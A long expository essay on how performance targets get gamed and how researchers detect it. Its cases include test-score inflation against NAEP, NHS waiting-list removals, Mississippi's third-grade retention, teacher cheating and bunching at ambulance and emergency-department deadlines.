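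In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) compared trends on state tests and NAEP in several states and found considerable score inflation, even though the states had quite different testing systems. He then examined individual questions on NAEP and TAAS, the Texas test. Some obvious differences between the two, such as NAEP's use of written answers and calculators, could not explain why TAAS scores had risen faster. Differences in the skills tested and the format of the questions explained the faster rise in fourth grade but not in eighth.

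The fourth-grade result fits coaching and reallocation, since pupils seem to have improved most at what TAAS emphasized. Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the scores are for. The gains reflected better mastery of the skills on TAAS, but may have overstated how much pupils improved at mathematics in general. The eighth-grade result is harder to interpret. Pupils may have tried harder on TAAS as the stakes rose, or schools may have changed who took it. Jacob's comparison rules out some explanations but does not show which of the others is right.

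Few studies go into this much detail, partly because researchers need the cooperation of the officials whose results they want to check. Koretz said that he and others had often been refused, and that asking a state's school chief for permission to look for score inflation was "politically rather hard to do". Like the authorities Goodhart described, who announce a target, these officials want to be able to claim success.

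### The size of the gap today

The most recent estimate, from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026, revised in August), covers a much larger part of the country. The paper compared two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024 for the same state, subject and grade, using reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. It excluded 2019 to 2022, which included the pandemic, and any period in which a state had changed its test or pass marks. That left 628 pairs of changes.

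On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. If this continued for a decade on the same test, the gap would grow by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to make a median pupil appear to be at the 60th percentile. In the post-2015 periods studied, NAEP scores fell by an average of about 0.02 every two years while state scores rose by about 0.03. Officials in a typical state could therefore report modest progress while NAEP showed a slight decline.

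Earlier estimates were higher. Jacob's figures for four states in the 1990s and Andrew Ho's for 26 states between 2003 and 2005 both came to about 0.08. The newer figure may be lower because schools inflate scores less than they used to, but the studies also cover different states and use different methods.

The method of reardon and colleagues treats each observed change as a true change plus error, which matters a great deal over periods as short as two years. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject, and the researchers estimate that 45% of the variation in its observed changes is real. State tests cover nearly all pupils but have another source of error. Testers compare each new version with the previous year's using a limited set of questions common to both. If pupils happen to find those questions unusually easy or hard, the state's average shifts.

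States do not publish the size of this linking error, so the researchers had to infer it. They measured how much a state's progress differed between grades on its own test and subtracted the real variation estimated from NAEP. The remainder implies an error of about 0.055 to 0.063 standard deviations in a typical two-year change. That is larger than the average gap between the tests, so a gap of 0.05 in any one state is weak evidence that its scores are inflated.

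Their estimate of how closely the two tests agree depends heavily on this error. If state tests had no such error, the correlation between true changes on the two tests since 2015 would be 0.58. After allowing for it, the researchers put the correlation between 0.74 and 0.83. A May 2026 draft by reardon and colleagues gave a wider range, from 0.6 to 0.9. In either range, states that improve more on their own tests usually improve more on NAEP too. But a high correlation does not rule out inflation, because it would be the same if every state's scores on its own test rose by an extra 0.05.

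The researchers do not claim that the whole gap is inflation. State tests follow the state's own standards, so pupils who learn that curriculum better should gain more on them than on NAEP. State tests of English may also include skills that NAEP's reading test omits, which may help explain why the gap is somewhat larger in reading than in mathematics. Less innocent explanations include coaching, extra attention for pupils near a pass mark, selecting who takes the test, and cheating.

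Some inflation seems likely, because state scores rose faster in all six two-year periods and theories of inflation predict a gap in that direction. Nobody has worked out how much of the 0.05 it explains. Pupils could also lose out if the curriculum explanation is right. Schools that follow state standards by giving up material that only NAEP covers are reallocating instruction, and whether this harms pupils depends on how much that material matters.

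### Stakes or security

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps, a longtime critic of this research, blames lax test security for score inflation and denies that high stakes cause it. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, reported that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. School districts bought and ran these tests themselves, so staff could look at the questions beforehand, give pupils extra time and reuse the same version every year.

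Phelps points out that only one of the tests Cannell studied had important legal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. He found that scores were most inflated in states that generally performed poorly, whether or not they had a separate high-stakes testing program. He also faults the 1991 experiment because its report named neither the district nor the tests.

This is good evidence that scores can be inflated without formal penalties or bonuses, but it does not rule out other incentives. Phelps himself writes that the scores mattered to administrators, who could advertise them as proof of their own performance. Some of the researchers he criticizes counted newspaper coverage as high stakes, so part of the disagreement is about what "high stakes" means. Cannell's data are also poorly suited to testing the effect of formal stakes, since nearly all the inflated tests lacked them.

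Better security for the TAAS papers would not have stopped teachers from coaching pupils on old questions that the state had released. Jacob's fourth-grade result also fits coaching better than tampering, because staff who changed pupils' answers would presumably have raised scores on every kind of question, including those that resembled NAEP's.

Phelps has a point about Texas, though. Teachers there gave TAAS to their own pupils, while other people administered NAEP, so comparing the two tests cannot fully separate the effect of stakes from that of security. Both probably matter, because stakes give people a reason to raise scores by any available means and weak security gives them more ways to do it.

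### What pupils gained

Even when test scores are inflated, part of the rise can reflect real learning. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every state to test pupils annually and hold schools responsible for the results. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) measured the law's effect with NAEP scores, which coaching for a state test should not raise much. The law changed less in states that already had similar systems, so the paper used them as a comparison group for states that had to create one.

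By 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' mathematics scores by about 0.22 standard deviations, close to the gain of about 0.25 that Klein and colleagues cite for small classes in Tennessee. Eighth graders also improved in mathematics, especially those who had been doing badly. Bellwether's *The Impact of Standards-Based Accountability* (2020), a summary by an education nonprofit, notes that gains were particularly large among low-income, Black and Latino pupils. Dee and Jacob found no evidence of a gain in reading.

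Bruce Fuller and colleagues at the University of California had concluded from NAEP scores that fourth graders' progress slowed after the law came in. But they compared the years before and after the law, which cannot separate its effect from other changes. Studies of the state systems of the 1990s support Dee and Jacob's more favorable result. In one, described in Education Next, Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb found that NAEP mathematics scores grew faster between 1996 and 2000 in states with stronger accountability. Hanushek and Raymond (2004), in *Does School Accountability Lead to Improved Student Performance*, also used NAEP and found that these systems had raised achievement.

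In mathematics, Campbell's first law held better than his second. Pupils did learn more, though state scores exaggerated how much. These studies do not settle whether the trade-off was worthwhile, because higher NAEP mathematics scores do not show what happened to music or history.

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) follows pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood, tracking their education and earnings. These outcomes measure knowledge only indirectly, but a school could not coach its pupils to earn more at 25. Texas rated schools largely by the share of pupils who passed the TAAS test, and it raised the lower thresholds over time, so a school could risk a bad rating with one year's pupils but be fairly safe with another's. The paper uses this variation to compare pupils who attended the same school under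 different amounts of pressure.

When a school was in danger of the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher in mathematics, were later more likely to complete a four-year degree, and earned more at 25. When a school was close to earning one of the better ratings, its pupils did not benefit overall, and the weakest were less likely to get a degree and earned less. These schools had placed more of their weak pupils in special education, which kept those pupils' scores from counting.

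Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. A hypothetical school has 200 pupils, of whom 70 pass, and needs a pass rate of 40% to avoid the lowest rating. It can either help ten more pupils pass or exempt 25 who would fail. A second school of the same size, where 150 pass, needs 80% for a better rating. It can either help ten more pupils pass or exempt only 13 who would fail. Each exemption therefore raises the pass rate more at the stronger school, which can reach its target without changing how it teaches.

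The first school has 130 failing pupils, too many to hide, and risks being publicly labelled a failure. Teaching those pupils more mathematics is more practical than hiding them, and Deming and colleagues found that weak pupils in schools like this later earned more mathematics credits.

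## Figures improved by changing who is counted or what is recorded

The Texas schools that put weak pupils in special education raised their pass rates without teaching those pupils any more mathematics. Leaving out low scorers can raise any average in the same way. If eight pupils score 70 and two score 30, the average is 62. Without the two weakest, it is 70, although nobody has learned anything. A teacher could also get an average of 70 by keeping all ten pupils and falsely recording the two low marks as 70.

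A change in who is counted can alter an average by accident. *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)* (Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson, 2026) describes how Hurricane Katrina drove thousands of low-scoring pupils out of New Orleans, which immediately raised the city's average score. In El Paso, Texas, officials deliberately kept transfer students from Mexico, who tended to score low, from taking the state's tenth-grade tests.

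### Surgeons who can choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that listed hospitals' and surgeons' death rates for heart bypass surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients a year. Ninety of them have a 1% risk of dying, and ten very sick ones have a 20% risk, so on average 2.9 die. If the surgeon turns the ten away, the published death rate falls from 2.9% to 1%. But if those ten have a 40% risk of dying without the operation, an average of 4.9 of the original 100 patients die.

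Both states adjusted their figures for how sick the patients were, but surgeons could still improve their results by refusing patients who were sicker than the records showed. The adjustment relied on recorded facts such as age and medical history, and a surgeon who examines a patient can see more than that. Among patients to whom the formula assigns a 20% risk of death, half may really have a 10% risk and half a 30% risk. A surgeon who can tell them apart and accepts only the safer half will have half as many deaths as the formula predicts and will look excellent.

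Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by studying older Americans who had a heart attack, whether or not they then had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states between 1987 and 1994. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients, as measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Sicker patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat. Patients and hospitals also became better matched, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

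Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reported more favorable results for New York's program: deaths after bypass surgery fell faster among the state's older patients than in the country as a whole, with no sign that New Yorkers were having to go elsewhere for the operation. But a death rate after surgery covers only people who had surgery, and selection changes who they are. The heart-attack study is a better guide to what happened to patients overall, although it covers only the program's first few years.

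### Removals from the English waiting list

The National Health Service (NHS) in England keeps a waiting list for planned hospital care. The list counts pathways, and one patient can be on several. A pathway begins with a referral and ends when treatment starts or when a doctor or patient decides against treatment. The NHS is supposed to start treatment within 18 weeks on 92% of pathways, and the government set an interim target of 65% for March 2026.

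A waiting list of more than seven million entries will include some that should be removed, such as duplicate referrals and entries for patients who have paid for private treatment, moved abroad or died. Hospital staff call finding these entries validation. It is legitimate and useful, because a hospital that stops booking appointments for people who no longer need them can see others sooner. But removing a patient by mistake shortens the list by the same amount.

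In 2025–26, the NHS paid hospitals £33 for each waiting-list pathway they closed above an agreed baseline, according to *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a record of ministers' answers that the Conservative MP Stuart Andrew sent to the statistics regulator. The payments totalled £32.5 million over the year, enough for about 986,000 extra closures if all of it was paid at that rate. On this description, a hospital earns as much for removing someone who never answered a letter as for removing someone who has already had the operation. To protect patients, the rules require a clinician to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor, but ministers gave no figures on how often hospitals complied.

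Critics have concentrated on a different number, the "unreported removals", which are pathways that leave the list without being reported as completed. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, noticed that the list was shrinking in May 2025 even though hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new ones. Unreported removals account for the gap between the expected list (the list at the start of the month, plus new pathways, minus completed ones) and the shorter list at the end of the month. Findlay (2026), in *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, compares this calculation to checking a bank statement. Between April and November 2025, 14.46 million pathways left the list and hospitals reported 12.39 million of them as completed, so about 2.07 million were unreported removals.

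The 2.07 million unreported removals include patients who were treated. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) explains that if a hospital records an operation after the monthly deadline, the pathway leaves the list but never appears among the completed ones. The same can happen when a patient misses a first appointment or is referred to a hospital that does not perform the procedure. The 2.07 million also cannot be matched to the £33 payments, because hospitals report some of the pathways they close through validation as ordinary completions.

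Health minister Karin Smyth replied for the government in June 2026 that over 85% of removals are "made as a result of patient care" and that unreported removals are below their pre-pandemic level (Westminster Brief, *Waiting Lists*, 2026). The second claim is correct, since unreported removals made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and have made up 14% since 2021. The first claim uses "care" loosely, because completed pathways include those of patients who declined treatment or died waiting for it. According to NHS England's breakdown, only half of completed pathways ended because treatment had started.

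NHS England also examined why unreported removals happen. It compared completed pathways with about 113,000 unreported removals from 2025 for which the hospital had recorded a reason.

| Reason | Unreported removals | Completed pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment started | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat | 23% | 29% |
| Patient missed first appointment | 11% | 1% |

It also linked removals to hospital records. At least 73% of unreported removals involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87% of completed pathways. These findings are evidence against the suspicion that hospitals are mostly deleting people who still need treatment. But *NHS* (Smyth, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, puts unreported removals at 3.18 million for 2025–26, so the sample of 113,000 is less than 4% of a year's total. The sample is also not random, and hospitals that record a reason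 may be more careful about whom they remove.

The strongest grounds for suspicion come from March 2026, when the interim target was due. Health & Protection reported 1,953,170 new pathways and 1,711,407 completed ones that month, which should have lengthened the waiting list by about 242,000, but the list fell by about 110,000. A Press Association analysis in Newswav's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* found 351,835 unreported removals in March, up from 261,553 in February. The NHS met its 65% target, but experts quoted in the Health Service Journal's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* said that most of March's improvement came from the removals.

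The additional removals account for most of the fall in the list's length. With February's number of removals, the list would have fallen by only about 20,000. They had less effect on the target measure, the share of pathways under 18 weeks. That share was 62.6% at the end of February, when the list stood at 7.22 million, according to Healthcare Management's *Target could be 'narrowly missed' despite waiting times progress*. If all of the roughly 90,000 additional removals in March were of pathways that had passed 18 weeks, putting them back would lower March's share from 65% to about 64.2%. The additional removals may therefore have decided whether the NHS met its target, but they explain at most about a third of the month's rise in the share.

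*Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (Nuffield Trust, 2026) reports that the list grew again in April. By August it had reached 7.37 million, according to *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* (Turner, 2026). One would expect this if hospitals had saved up their list-cleaning for the deadline, which would make the March figure look better even if every removal was correct. List-cleaning does not explain every fall, though. Findlay found nothing unusual about the removals in November 2025, when the list dropped by 87,000 and newspapers suspected list-cleaning.

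The published statistics do not show whether hospitals removed people who still needed care. The Office for Statistics Regulation told Andrew that they do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those removed without treatment, or identify people who later return to the list. The second gap matters more, because many patients removed by mistake would presumably ask for another referral. A rise in the share who came back as the payments began would be good evidence of gaming. The health department does not hold a central count of pathways closed through validation. According to its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, NHS England plans to study the reasons for removals in more depth in summer and autumn 2026.

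Patients can also go missing when nobody is trying to improve a figure. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, warns in *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026) that patients can "drop off" the worklists in the electronic referral system. Watson and Fisher describe one such list, which automatically deletes a referral after 180 days without action. Some of these patients may never have appeared in the official figures.

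### Mississippi's held-back readers

Between 2013 and 2019, the average reading score of Mississippi's fourth graders rose by 11 points on NAEP, the federal test that researchers use to audit state results. This moved Mississippi, the country's poorest state, from 49th place to 29th (von Hippel and Hogan, 2026, *Yes, Virginia, There Was a Mississippi Miracle*). A 2013 law had introduced new teacher training and sent reading coaches to weak schools. It also required third graders to pass a reading test before moving up to fourth grade, a rule that first applied in spring 2015.

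Wainer and colleagues argue that making weak readers repeat third grade explains most of Mississippi's gain in fourth-grade NAEP reading scores. Pupils who repeat third grade are not in fourth grade when their classmates take the test, so the average leaves out the weakest readers. If scores are normally distributed, removing the lowest fraction p raises the mean by φ(z) / (1 − p) standard deviations, where z is the cut-off score and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. Removing the bottom 10% raises the mean by about 0.195 standard deviations. Wainer and colleagues put the effect in Mississippi at 0.25 standard deviations or more, allowing for pupils held back in earlier grades. Camilli (2026), in *NEPC Review*, gives their estimate as about 9.2 NAEP points.

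The formula is correct, but Noah Spencer objects in *Last post on the estimated effects of Mississippi school reforms* that it describes pupils who never take the test. Pupils who repeat third grade usually reach fourth grade a year later and can be tested then. Spencer's 2024 study credited the law with much of the gain.

Holding back weak readers raises the fourth-grade mean much more in the first year than in later years. Suppose a state holds back the weakest 10% of readers before fourth grade every year. In the first year, the fourth-grade mean rises by 0.195 standard deviations because those students are missing. In the second year, the previous year's repeaters arrive. The 90% who moved up on time still average 0.195 above the old mean, but the repeaters started out 1.755 below it, and these amounts cancel out when weighted by group size. The overall mean therefore rises only by a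 tenth of whatever the repeaters gained from their extra year. If they improved by half a standard deviation, it would be 0.05 above the old mean. To raise it by 0.25, they would have to improve by 2.5 standard deviations, which would make the state's weakest readers better than average.

The timing is also evidence against the claim by Wainer and colleagues. The table uses the retention rates in *The Mississippi Miracle*, a follow-up article by Robinson and Wainer in Skeptic, and assumes that held-back pupils repeat the grade once and stay in the state.

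| NAEP year | Third graders held back the previous spring, so missing | Third graders held back a year earlier, so now in fourth grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.6% | 8% |
| 2019 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 7.1% | 9.4% |

Each time, more repeaters had reached fourth grade than were missing from it. About half of the 11-point rise had already happened by early 2015, before schools had held anyone back under the law. The highest retention rate that Wainer and colleagues cite, 9.6% in 2018–19, applies to pupils who repeated the grade after the 2019 NAEP. The follow-up article repeats the calculation for 2017 and again leaves out the repeaters who had since reached fourth grade.

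Camilli's July 2026 review estimated the distortion separately. Mississippi already held back about 3.3% of third graders before the law, so Camilli simulated removing a further 2.4%. These pupils came mostly, but not entirely, from among the weaker readers, because not every weak reader fails the state's test. Removing them raised the average by 1.07 points, close to Spencer's estimate of about one point. The simulation does not add repeaters back when they rejoin the tested group, so even one point may be too high. Over the same six years, Mississippi's average rose 4.8 points more than that of Louisiana, a similar state that had no third-grade rule of this kind at the time. Holding pupils back therefore explains only a small part of the gain.

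Mississippi's law seems to have helped mainly weak readers, as intended. Between 2013 and 2019, in Camilli's comparison with Louisiana, Mississippi gained 10.6 points more at the 10th percentile but only 0.9 more at the 90th. This weakens a popular argument in Mississippi's favor. The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager to declare Mississippi a myth* points out that scores rose by 13 points at both percentiles between 2005 and 2024, and that holding back weak pupils could not have helped the strongest. That is true of the two decades as a whole, but something other than the law probably explains the longer rise.

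Some of the skeptics' other objections are still valid. Mississippi's scores were already rising before the law, so the law can't explain the whole gain. Robinson and Wainer report that the share of fourth graders who took NAEP with accommodations such as extra time grew from 1% in 2003 to 12% in 2024. This probably raised scores somewhat, though they do not estimate by how much. Since 2005, eighth-grade reading scores have risen by only 2 points, compared with 15 in fourth grade. Spencer finds that the law's effects on state test scores last until at least seventh grade but shrink over time. If so, the children did read better at nine but benefited less than their fourth-grade scores suggest.

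Camilli raises a more serious doubt about whether NAEP still works as an audit in Mississippi. Officials consulted NAEP's frameworks when they revised the state test, so preparing pupils for one may raise their scores on the other. Schools also did a great deal of preparation. Third graders sat more than 11 hours of state tests in 2014–15, and an earlier study of four districts found that teachers in the two low-performing ones stopped teaching content for the last part of the year to drill for the test.

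Still, a test with consequences can lead to real teaching. *What happens when a child is told they might have to repeat third grade* (Barnum, 2026) reports on two new studies, from Ohio and Indiana. Pupils who narrowly failed a reading test went on to learn more, even though most of them never repeated the grade. Mississippi's fourth graders most likely do read better than they used to, but it is uncertain how much of the gain is reading ability and how much is practice at tests like NAEP.

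### Altered answer sheets

In Chicago, some teachers changed their pupils' answers after a test. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two signs of this in the city's elementary schools during the 1990s. The first is a class whose scores jump one year and drop back the next, because the higher scores didn't reflect what the pupils knew. The second is a block of identical answers across a class, which can appear when a teacher with little time fills in the same run of answers on many sheets. Sometimes the block covers hard questions, even though the pupils missed easy ones.

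An excellent teacher can produce a jump in scores, and pupils who have just studied a topic together may give the same answers. But these two signs of cheating are unlikely to appear together by chance. Suppose an investigator takes 1,000 classrooms and lists the most suspicious 5% on each sign. If the signs were unrelated, only about two or three classrooms would be on both lists. If 30 are on both, cheating probably accounts for most of them.

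Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true rate may be higher, because their method would miss a teacher who changed a few scattered answers. They also found that cheating responded to incentives, becoming more common in low-scoring classrooms after the city began using the tests to decide which pupils to hold back and which schools to put on probation.

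*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) describes how a school district allowed a check of a method for detecting cheating by teachers. In 2002, officials retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision, a few weeks after the original test. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged but held up in those with large gains and normal answer sheets. The retest served as an audit that cleared good teachers as well as exposing dishonest ones.

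In some Atlanta classrooms, scanners detected far more wrong answers erased and replaced with right ones on tests than pupils could plausibly have changed themselves. In 2011, investigators appointed by Georgia's governor reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, of whom 82 confessed.

The investigators blamed the district's targets and a culture of fear. Because the targets rose every year, a school that had cheated once then had to improve on its own false score, which honest teaching could rarely achieve. The cheating also harmed pupils, since a child whose teacher had corrected a failing paper appeared not to need help and could lose the extra lessons that the real score would have brought.

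### Waiting times and vaccinations on paper

In 2014, a scandal broke over falsified waiting times at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona. The Department of Veterans Affairs wanted patients to get appointments within 14 days, and managers' performance reviews took waiting times into account. The department's inspector general checked the files of 226 veterans who had sought a first primary-care appointment. The hospital had reported that they waited 24 days on average, but they had actually waited 115.

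Some schedulers found the next free appointment and entered its date as the one the patient had asked for, so the recorded wait was zero. The inspectors also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for care but were missing from the official electronic list. Early news reports said that as many as 40 patients had died while waiting. In the final report, the inspector general could not establish that delays had caused any deaths, but identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died.

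The inspectors could prove this because they followed individual patients from request to appointment, which nobody outside the NHS can do with England's published totals.

Governments can also exaggerate what they report to donors. From 2000, the vaccine alliance GAVI offered poor countries $20 for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared the official reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask parents about their children's vaccinations and look at vaccination cards. In the 51 countries that received the payments, official reports implied that 13.9 million additional children had been vaccinated, while the surveys implied 7.4 million.

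Some of the difference may be honest error. Officials often know only roughly how many children live in a district, clinics may count doses given to children of the wrong age, and parents misremember. But these errors existed before the payments and affect other vaccines too. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) examined African countries and concluded that governments had misreported vaccination rates in response to GAVI's rewards.

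The surveys still found millions more vaccinated children, so the reported progress was real but exaggerated. Based on the survey figures, GAVI should have paid about $150 million. It had paid about $290 million, or roughly $39 for each additional child instead of $20.

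## Cut-offs and clocks

GAVI paid governments the same $20 for every child reported as vaccinated. Many other targets have a cut-off, such as a pass mark for pupils or an eight-minute limit for ambulances to arrive. People working toward such a target gain most by improving cases that just miss the cut-off, and little or nothing by improving the rest.

Suppose the pass mark is 60, and a teacher has ten spare hours, each of which will raise one pupil's mark by one point. Five pupils are on 58, one is on 30 and one is on 85. If the ministry judges the teacher by the average mark, it makes no difference who gets the hours. If it counts passes, the teacher can add five passes by spending two hours with each pupil on 58. The pupil on 30 would reach only 40 with all ten hours, and the pupil on 85 has already passed.

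When the cut-off is a deadline, every unfinished case gets closer to it as time passes. If the limit in an emergency department is four hours, a patient who has been there for three hours and fifty minutes is about to count as a failure, so staff have a strong reason to hurry. Once the limit has passed, that reason is gone, because a wait of five hours counts the same as a wait of fifteen hours.

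Statisticians can often see the response in the data. Waiting times usually form a fairly smooth curve, so about as many patients should leave just before four hours as just after. If far more leave just before, the cases are bunching at the deadline. To measure this, a statistician fits a curve to the data well away from the deadline and extends it through the deadline. Suppose the curve predicts 100 departures in each ten-minute interval, but 180 patients leave in the last interval before the deadline and 20 in the first one after it. Then about 80 departures have moved from after the deadline to before it. Staff may have treated those 80 patients faster, sent them home too soon or written down a false time, and the bunching alone is not enough to tell which.

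### Pupils near the pass mark

Chicago attached consequences to test scores twice, first through its own reforms in 1996 and then under the No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. Both systems gave great weight to the number of pupils who reached a set standard. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared pupils who took the tests after each reform with earlier pupils with similar starting scores. After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range made notable gains in reading and mathematics, but the weakest pupils did not.

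The required standard differed between grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that teachers shift their attention toward whichever pupils are near the current standard. This pattern is harder to explain by pupils' needs alone, although weak pupils might gain less from any reform, for instance because they need more help than a classroom teacher can give.

These gains were on the high-stakes tests, so coaching may explain some of them. Even so, the weakest pupils apparently got less of whatever teachers were providing. Dee and Jacob's finding that the 2002 law helped low-scoring eighth graders in mathematics does not contradict this. They studied the whole country, and the weakest pupils in a low-scoring city were probably much further from the pass mark than a typical weak pupil elsewhere.

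If knowledge is good for people, it is presumably as good for a pupil scoring 30 as for one scoring 58, but only the pupil scoring 58 is close enough to pass.

### Eight minutes to reach an emergency

All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the same target for ambulance crews to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) treated this as a natural experiment because only England publicly shamed the services that missed the target.

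From 2002 to 2005, the English government rated each ambulance service from zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars. The government publicly named these services as failing, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. Services in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had the same response-time target but no star ratings.

England met the target on average from 2003. Wales was supposed to meet it by the end of 2001 but never did. The authorities there lowered the requirement to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the Welsh service missed those targets too. Scotland's crews reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time from 2004, and Northern Ireland's reached 51% in 2005–06.

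Within England, the improvement was largest where the ratings put the most pressure. The table shows how many services met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 in the last.

| Standard | Role in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
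| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The third row looks like the reallocation that happens in schools, although here the government wanted some of it. An ambulance service ought to put a possible heart attack ahead of a sprained ankle.

A comparison of four countries can't isolate the effect of the ratings. Auditors blamed the Welsh service's failures on rigid shift patterns, old vehicles and weak management. Scotland and Northern Ireland also set later dates for meeting the target, so part of their poor record comes from years before they were due to meet it. Money does not seem to explain the difference, since Wales spent more per head than rural services in England. Bevan and Hamblin think the threat to reputations drove the English improvement, but acknowledge that the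 threat to chief executives' jobs may have mattered as well.

### Corrected times

Some of England's improvement was false. Inspectors discovered that staff at one service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. They then checked the response times of every English service and found signs of the same practice in about a third.

At an honest service, the number of responses fell gradually from one minute to the next, with no jump at eight minutes. Other services had a step or a tall spike at that point. To test whether a break was real, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls with response times between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the services with a clear break, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval. One service had a spike at every minute because its staff rounded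 times to the nearest minute, which is bad record-keeping but not gaming.

The inspectors estimated that corrections had raised a service's reported performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was real. That is probably right, but the test for bunching would miss some kinds of gaming. If a service starts its clock late, every recorded time becomes shorter and no break appears at eight minutes. There would also be no sharp break if controllers put distant calls in a less urgent category before sending anyone.

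Each service decided what counted as category A, and the share of calls put there varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose the category to suit the target, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, a government audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category after the ambulance arrived. In Wiltshire, control-room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although the inspectors had already identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

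Eight minutes is not a medical boundary either. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that ambulance crews reached within 14 minutes, 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8% would have survived if crews had arrived within eight minutes, and 10% if they had arrived within five. A crew that takes five minutes instead of seven may save a life without improving performance against the target, and arriving one second after eight minutes is hardly worse than arriving on time. Yet the inspectors reported that staff commonly felt that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient "is seen as a failure".

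Some services allegedly kept their ambulances in towns, where they could reach most calls in time, at the expense of rural patients. The 14- and 19-minute targets limited this practice. Bevan and Hamblin recommended measuring how often crews restarted a patient's heart, but the star ratings did not include this. England's record therefore shows that ambulances arrived sooner, but not how many more people survived.

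### Four hours in the emergency department

Hospitals also had a clock, which started when a patient entered the emergency department. Some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident they could deal with them in time.

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours. The government set the standard at 98% and lowered it to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for a visit. Managers who kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. Departments installed software that alerted doctors as a patient neared the deadline, for example by changing the color of the screen.

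Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the four-hour waiting time target using 24.7 million emergency department visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They could not compare outcomes before and after the target, because there were no systematic records from before it, or compare hospitals with and without it, because it applied to every English hospital at once. Instead, they used the bunching of departures just before the deadline. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary of the research by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, reports that more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the deadline.

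False recording does not seem to explain the spike. If staff had invented times, some final digits would probably have appeared more often than others. By this test, fewer than 1% of records were wrong. Admissions, costs and deaths also changed abruptly at four hours, which would not have happened if staff had altered only the times.

Gruber and colleagues estimated what waits would have been without the target by counting departures in ten-minute intervals and fitting a smooth curve that left out those between 180 and 400 minutes. They chose the upper limit so that the surplus of patients before the deadline equalled the shortage after it. Comparing this curve with the real data, they found that the target had shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in that range, and by an average of 59 minutes for those whose departures moved from after the deadline to before it.

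The effect on treatment is harder to estimate, because patients with long waits tend to be sicker. Suppose 100 patients leave between three and four hours. Sixty would have left then without the target, and hospitals normally admit 30% of patients like them. The other 40 would have left later, and hospitals normally admit 50% of patients like them. We would therefore expect 18 + 20 = 38 admissions even if the target changed nobody's treatment. If hospitals admit 43, the target has caused five extra admissions.

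By this method, the target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. Doctors also ordered slightly more tests. But the additional admissions did not lead to significantly more procedures or longer stays, which suggests that many patients were admitted just to stop the clock. Total spending on the affected patients still rose by about 5%.

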